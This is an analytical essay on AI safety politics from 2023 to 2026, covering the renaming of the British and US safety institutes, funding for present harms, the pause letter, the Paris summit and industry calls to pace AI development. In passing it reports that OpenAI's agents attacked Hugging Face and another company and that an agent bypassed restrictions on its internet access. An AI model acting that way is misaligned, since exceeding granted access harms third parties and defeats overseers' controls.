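Governments also responded in 2023. In April the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce meant to help the country build and adopt AI as well as make it safe. Within months, as warnings about extinction were widely reported, the taskforce was working mainly on the dangers of the most powerful models. Money that ministers had announced largely for competitiveness thus went to safety, as happened in the nanotechnology programme, but this time safety researchers got most of it. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of the same name.

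Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Date | February 2025 | June 2025 |
| Money | About £66 million a year | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 |
| Main work after renaming | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, control of advanced models | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, foreign AI systems, voluntary standards |
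| Dropped or played down | Bias and freedom of speech | "Safety" as a reason for regulation |

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. His department also told the renamed centre to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. The British institute kept more of its original purpose, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control.

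The two institutes fit the lesson of the fuel cells fairly well. Ministers became much less keen on the word "safety", and President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day in office. But both institutes survived, because they had staff and work that the new governments still wanted and because they presented that work as security. The outcome was worse for people worried about discrimination, since Britain's government said explicitly that its institute would not focus on bias.

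### Whether extinction risk took money from present harms

The institute dropped bias from its remit when ministers were talking less about extinction, so the decision supports the distraction hypothesis less than it first appears to. A better test is what happened to organisations that work on present harms when warnings of extinction became common. Hoes and Gilardi tested opinions rather than budgets. In late 2023, an AI governance analyst who sympathises more with people worried about extinction compared five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and the history of environmentalism.

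The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

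The analyst's model of the search data controlled for general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Most of the other estimates were close to zero. Well-known critics of present harms, such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the alarm as before it.

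The policy evidence was mixed. President Biden's executive order, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions about risk concerned subjects related to extinction. The organisers had said that other bodies were already dealing with present harms. Evidence from environmentalism was also inconclusive, since people who care about birds often fear climate catastrophe too.

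This makes a rapid collapse in funding for present harms very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out some distraction. ChatGPT brought money and attention to everything connected with AI, and the critics of present harms might have received even more of both if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so many of the 2023 decisions may have been under way before the warnings spread. The analyst acknowledged that each kind of evidence was weak on its own and that the search model probably left out other causes.

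### Hype and progress arrive together

The same difficulty affects nearly all of this research. When a technology really improves, people expect more of it and also spend more on it, so expectations and spending would rise together even if hype had no effect. Suppose that funding depends on real progress P and on hype H:

funding = b × P + c × H

and that a researcher can see only expectations, which are P + H. If progress and hype vary by the same amount and independently of each other, funding will appear to rise with expectations at a rate of

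(b + c) / 2

The rate is 5 whether funders respond only to real progress (b is 10 and c is 0) or only to hype (b is 0 and c is 10). More years of the same data wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

To isolate the effect of hype, researchers need something that changes expectations but not the technology. "A Rose.com by Any Other Name" (2001), by Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, examined 95 companies that changed to internet-sounding names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74 per cent more than expected from market movements, whether or not the companies did much business online. A new name doesn't improve a product, so hype almost certainly drove the gains. But these were investors in a bubble, and a research council with expert reviewers may be less easily swayed.

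There is no comparable example in AI safety funding. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the open letter calling for a pause appeared eight days later. The British taskforce got its £100 million in April, and the statement comparing AI with nuclear war came out in May. A minister who funded safety research that year could have been responding to the warnings or to their own experience of using the model.

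## Three public disputes over slowing AI, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew 31,810 signatures, but no laboratory agreed to pause. At a summit in Paris two years later, most governments wanted to talk about investment instead. By autumn 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were themselves asking for a slower pace, and the US president was refusing.

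### The pause letter and the statement on extinction

The Future of Life Institute expected people to object that a pause was impossible. It replied that society had already "hit pause" on other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as human cloning. It wanted a public, verifiable pause that covered every important developer, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused.

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, but much of the attention went to Elon Musk, who also signed. Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023), a South African reprint of the letter, named only Musk in its headline. He had registered xAI in the same month the letter was published. When the registration became public in April, critics suspected he wanted his competitors to wait while he caught up.

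Several well-known people replied that a pause couldn't work. Bill Gates told Reuters that he didn't see who could stop or whether every country would agree to stop. Eric Schmidt said that a six-month pause would simply benefit China. In July, Senator Blumenthal predicted that no pause would happen. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail and said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time.

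Altman's remark weakens the claim that nobody could stop. OpenAI did not announce until May 2024 that it had begun training its next frontier model, so it may have come close to doing what the letter asked without agreeing to it. But Google was already training its Gemini models in May 2023, and OpenAI's research continued throughout.

Amodei has since made a better argument against the letter. In September 2026 he wrote that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers had no good use for the extra time. The models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so he thought studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His objection is to the timing of the pause, and it leaves open whether the industry could have stopped. He also overlooks regulators, who could have used the six months.

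The Center for AI Safety followed on 30 May with a single 22-word sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. The statement didn't mention the pace of development, so critics couldn't object that China would keep developing AI.

Governments responded within months. Guterres made his proposals, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July, and in November the United States, China and more than twenty other countries signed a declaration on AI risk at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. AI had hardly changed between the March letter and the May statement. The statement may have been better received because its signatories were more powerful or because it asked for much less.

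### Paris, February 2025

The Bletchley summit had been about safety. France hosted the third summit in the series on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. President Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French AI.

Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". According to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*, he argued that "excessive regulation" could curb innovation. He also said that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the regulation would benefit the public or the incumbent.

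About sixty countries, including China, signed the summit's mild closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Britain refused partly because it thought the declaration did too little about national security, so a wish to move faster doesn't explain both refusals. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. He expected systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and thought governments were reacting too slowly.

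Hardly anyone with power at the Paris summit proposed slowing AI down, so nobody needed to argue that a slowdown was futile. Vance argued that AI would be enormously valuable and that the countries that built it would win. He combined a transformation claim with an appeal to rivalry between countries, but he did not claim that AI would arrive whatever governments did.

The turn away from safety had several possible causes. The United States had a new president. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model three weeks earlier, which made the race look closer. ChatGPT had been in use for two years without causing a catastrophe. In January 2026 Amodei put some of the blame on the people giving the warnings. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he thought "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024, when it was often expressed in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction",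 and that opinion had then swung towards opportunity. He called this unfortunate, because people were "considerably closer to real danger" in 2026 than in 2023.

### How the developers came to ask

In the same January essay, Amodei argued that democracies had to move fast to outpace autocracies, but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor. By the summer he was putting more weight on care. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-moving tree, who takes all day to say hello. Anthropic also said that month it would slow down if every rival did the same.

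In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and at least one other company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt.

A week after OpenAI disclosed its role, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories wanted the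 US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

This request was much smaller than the one in 2023. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) describes the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown ever became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

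Early in September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for a slowdown and proposed three steps towards it. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so that outsiders could check its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast they advance. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

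Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither reply endorsed the whole plan. The newsletter writer Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also supported it.

In 2023 the industry had mostly told outsiders that a pause was unworkable. Now the heads of four competing companies were saying that people could choose the pace of AI.

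### The replies of Trump, Vance and Zuckerberg

President Trump rejected the proposal the next day. Speaking to reporters at his golf resort in Ireland, he said that whoever wins with AI wins, and he called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said that what they warned of would never happen, according to *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Washington Post.

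Trump therefore gave two separate reasons for refusing: the stakes were too high for America to lose, and the danger wasn't real. Neither is a claim that AI is inevitable. "Whoever wins AI wins" is a transformation claim, and it supports racing only if a slowdown would let somebody else win. Speaker Johnson supplied that premise a few days later when he argued against a moratorium.

Vance was milder. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* reports that he acknowledged the risks and wanted to "regulate smartly", but also wanted to stay ahead of China. He found it "a little bit weird" that companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

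Mark Zuckerberg was the main dissenter among the developers. He implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His position leaves each company to choose its own pace, which doesn't address dangers that come from the race itself, because a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors.

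Chinese state media also attacked the plan. Alberto quotes a Global Times article that called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The White House, by contrast, feared that slowing down would help China. Amodei had given Beijing some grounds for suspicion. The Indian Express notes that he called for global coordination while also supporting restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

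### What governments accepted

In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought significant safety laws or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. She was right about laws, but on 25 September, after President Xi visited Washington, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China on "super intelligence", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

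Four days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes the accord's main measures as voluntary, including safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump called the accord "self-policing".

The administration rejected a slowdown, then within about two weeks accepted weaker versions of two of Amodei's other ideas, outside checks on companies and talks with China. This resembles the 2023 Senate hearings, where senators who dismissed a pause supported licensing. The race argument seems to have worked much better against slowing down than against other precautions. But a voluntary accord commits a government to very little, and Trump may have signed it partly to make binding rules look unnecessary. President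 Biden, who took the danger more seriously, had also started with voluntary commitments.

### Slowing down in the middle of a race

Several developers slowed some of their work anyway. In August OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

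Anthropic says its next pause, unlike these, did not follow an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help build more capable ones.

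The delay has a real cost if Amodei is right about the competition. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company with a three-month lead, six weeks is

6 / 13 ≈ 46 per cent

of it. However, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which will recover some of the time. On the other hand, Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

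The pauses count against the claim that competition makes any slowdown impossible, because the companies that slowed down were competing at the time. They do little to weaken the more modest claim that the industry as a whole will keep its pace. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models in November.

### Whether China would take the lead

The race argument assumes that a rival's speed doesn't depend on one's own. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* casts doubt on this assumption. Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from American ones by training on the outputs of their models, reading about techniques that have worked, and avoiding approaches that failed. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United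 States and would be 13 or 14 months behind without drafting.

If American companies held each new model for an extra six months before releasing it, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between them might not narrow much. The delay would give testers more time, but it wouldn't slow what American companies build in private.

Limiting the companies' computing power would slow development itself, and ChinaTalk expects that to cost part of the American lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that each step up in ability takes a multiple of the computing power of the step before. If the multiple were ten, a company that gave up half its computing power would fall behind by only

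log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3 of a step

The multiple is invented, and the estimates of China's lag are rough. China could also steal a model before its release, which is one reason Anthropic used its delay to work on security. But anyone who says a slowdown would give China the lead needs figures for how far ahead America is and how much of China's speed is independent of American progress. Neither Trump nor Vance offered any.

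### Suspicions about motive

Competition law generally forbids companies from agreeing to produce less, which they usually do to raise prices. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Whether a slowdown would work like a cartel depends on its rules. If every company had to wait equally long, the leaders would keep their lead. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so it burdens whichever company is ahead and gives the others time to catch up.

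Vance's remark about a Trojan horse expresses the suspicion that the companies want regulation for their own benefit, though IANS notes that he didn't explain what they would gain. Others suspect that the companies offer voluntary measures to avoid regulation. Amodei's November proposals are some evidence against this second suspicion. He asked for federal rules with mandatory audits and waiting periods, and he wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws. A company trying to avoid regulation would ask for a federal law that barred stricter state laws. But by then the Democrats had won the midterm elections and new rules had become more likely, so he also had reason to want to influence them.

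Outsiders can partly check one version of Ball's and Seymour's criticism, the suspicion that Anthropic was seeking publicity. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, and the company announced the delay eleven days later. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the real one. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already described a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. After the listing, the company presented the same delay as leadership on safety.

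The prospectus helps Anthropic's case more than it hurts it. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company moved something. Anthropic had also told investors before the sale that safety measures might slow it down relative to competitors, which does little to promote shares. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but a large index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. The embedded evaluators would provide better evidence than any of these inferences if Anthropic let them see its training schedule and publish their findings.

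A different complaint comes from people who fear AI more than Amodei does. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic sets an example on safety by racing towards superintelligence, which leads others to race too. He considers its safety standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the example isn't worth the added racing, even if everyone at the company is sincere.

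### What changed between the episodes

| | Spring 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task that a leading model completes half the time | 3.5 minutes | About 1 hour | At least 16 hours |
| Major attack by AI agents | None known | None known | Hugging Face |
| Who urged caution | Academics, then company heads | Some scientists and company heads | Company employees and heads |
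| US president | Biden | Trump | Trump |
| Main reply | A pause can't work | Building wins the race | Whoever wins AI wins, and the danger is exaggerated |

The task lengths come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), and measure how long the tasks take a skilled person. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable. The task lengths rose about 17-fold between the first episode and the second, and at least 16-fold between the second and the third. But governments paid less attention to safety in Paris than at Bletchley, and more in 2026 than in Paris. Since capabilities rose by similar factors in both intervals, rising capabilities alone can't explain both changes.

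A serious incident wasn't necessary for governments to take safety concerns seriously either, since they responded in 2023 without one. The attack probably helped in 2026. Participants in Engagious's focus groups, for instance, found the account of it more persuasive than warnings from executives. But the attack can't have started the developers' change of mind, because Anthropic had made its conditional offer to slow down a month earlier. Amodei cites both the attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors as his reasons for going further in September.

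The change of president could explain much of the turn between 2023 and 2025, but not why the same administration that refused to sign a mild declaration in Paris signed an accord on auditing nineteen months later and opened a dialogue with China. By then the incident, stronger models, warnings from the industry's own leaders and an approaching election had all added to the pressure for such steps. Most Americans wanted slower development even before the attack, so public opinion may have mattered too.

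Comparing people within a single episode removes some of these complications. Amodei and Trump spoke a day apart, after the same attack and with the same models in existence, but reached opposite conclusions. The facts about AI can't explain that difference, but each man's beliefs about those facts could, and so could his interests. Both before and after the attack on Hugging Face, Vance voiced the same suspicion of companies that ask for regulation, so the attack doesn't seem to have changed his mind about their motives, though he acknowledged the risks more readily afterward.

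### What three cases can settle

Five factors with two possible values each can combine in 32 ways, and the three disputes cover only three of these combinations. Studying the disputes more closely will not show how much each factor contributed.

The effect of the race argument is even harder to estimate because someone influential made it in all three disputes. To learn whether it weakens a warning, one would need a similar dispute in which nobody mentioned China. Three cases are still enough to show that developers don't always say the pace of AI development is fixed, and that a government can reject a slowdown because of competition while accepting other precautions.

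Investors don't seem to think the pace of AI is fixed. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reports that after the Democrats won the midterms, the Nasdaq index fell 5.5 per cent in a day and the chipmaker AMD fell 17.3 per cent, as investors worried about limits on data centres. They may also have been worried about other Democratic policies. One banker told NDTV that data centres already under construction would keep progress on track until 2028 whatever the new Congress did.

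The new Congress will allow a somewhat cleaner comparison in 2027, because a different party will control the legislature while the president stays the same and the attack on Hugging Face is still recent. WPXI expects the Democrats to struggle to enact AI rules, partly because Trump has opposed anything that might hinder the industry. If they pass limits on the pace of development and he vetoes them, citing China, it will at least be clear where the race argument made a difference.
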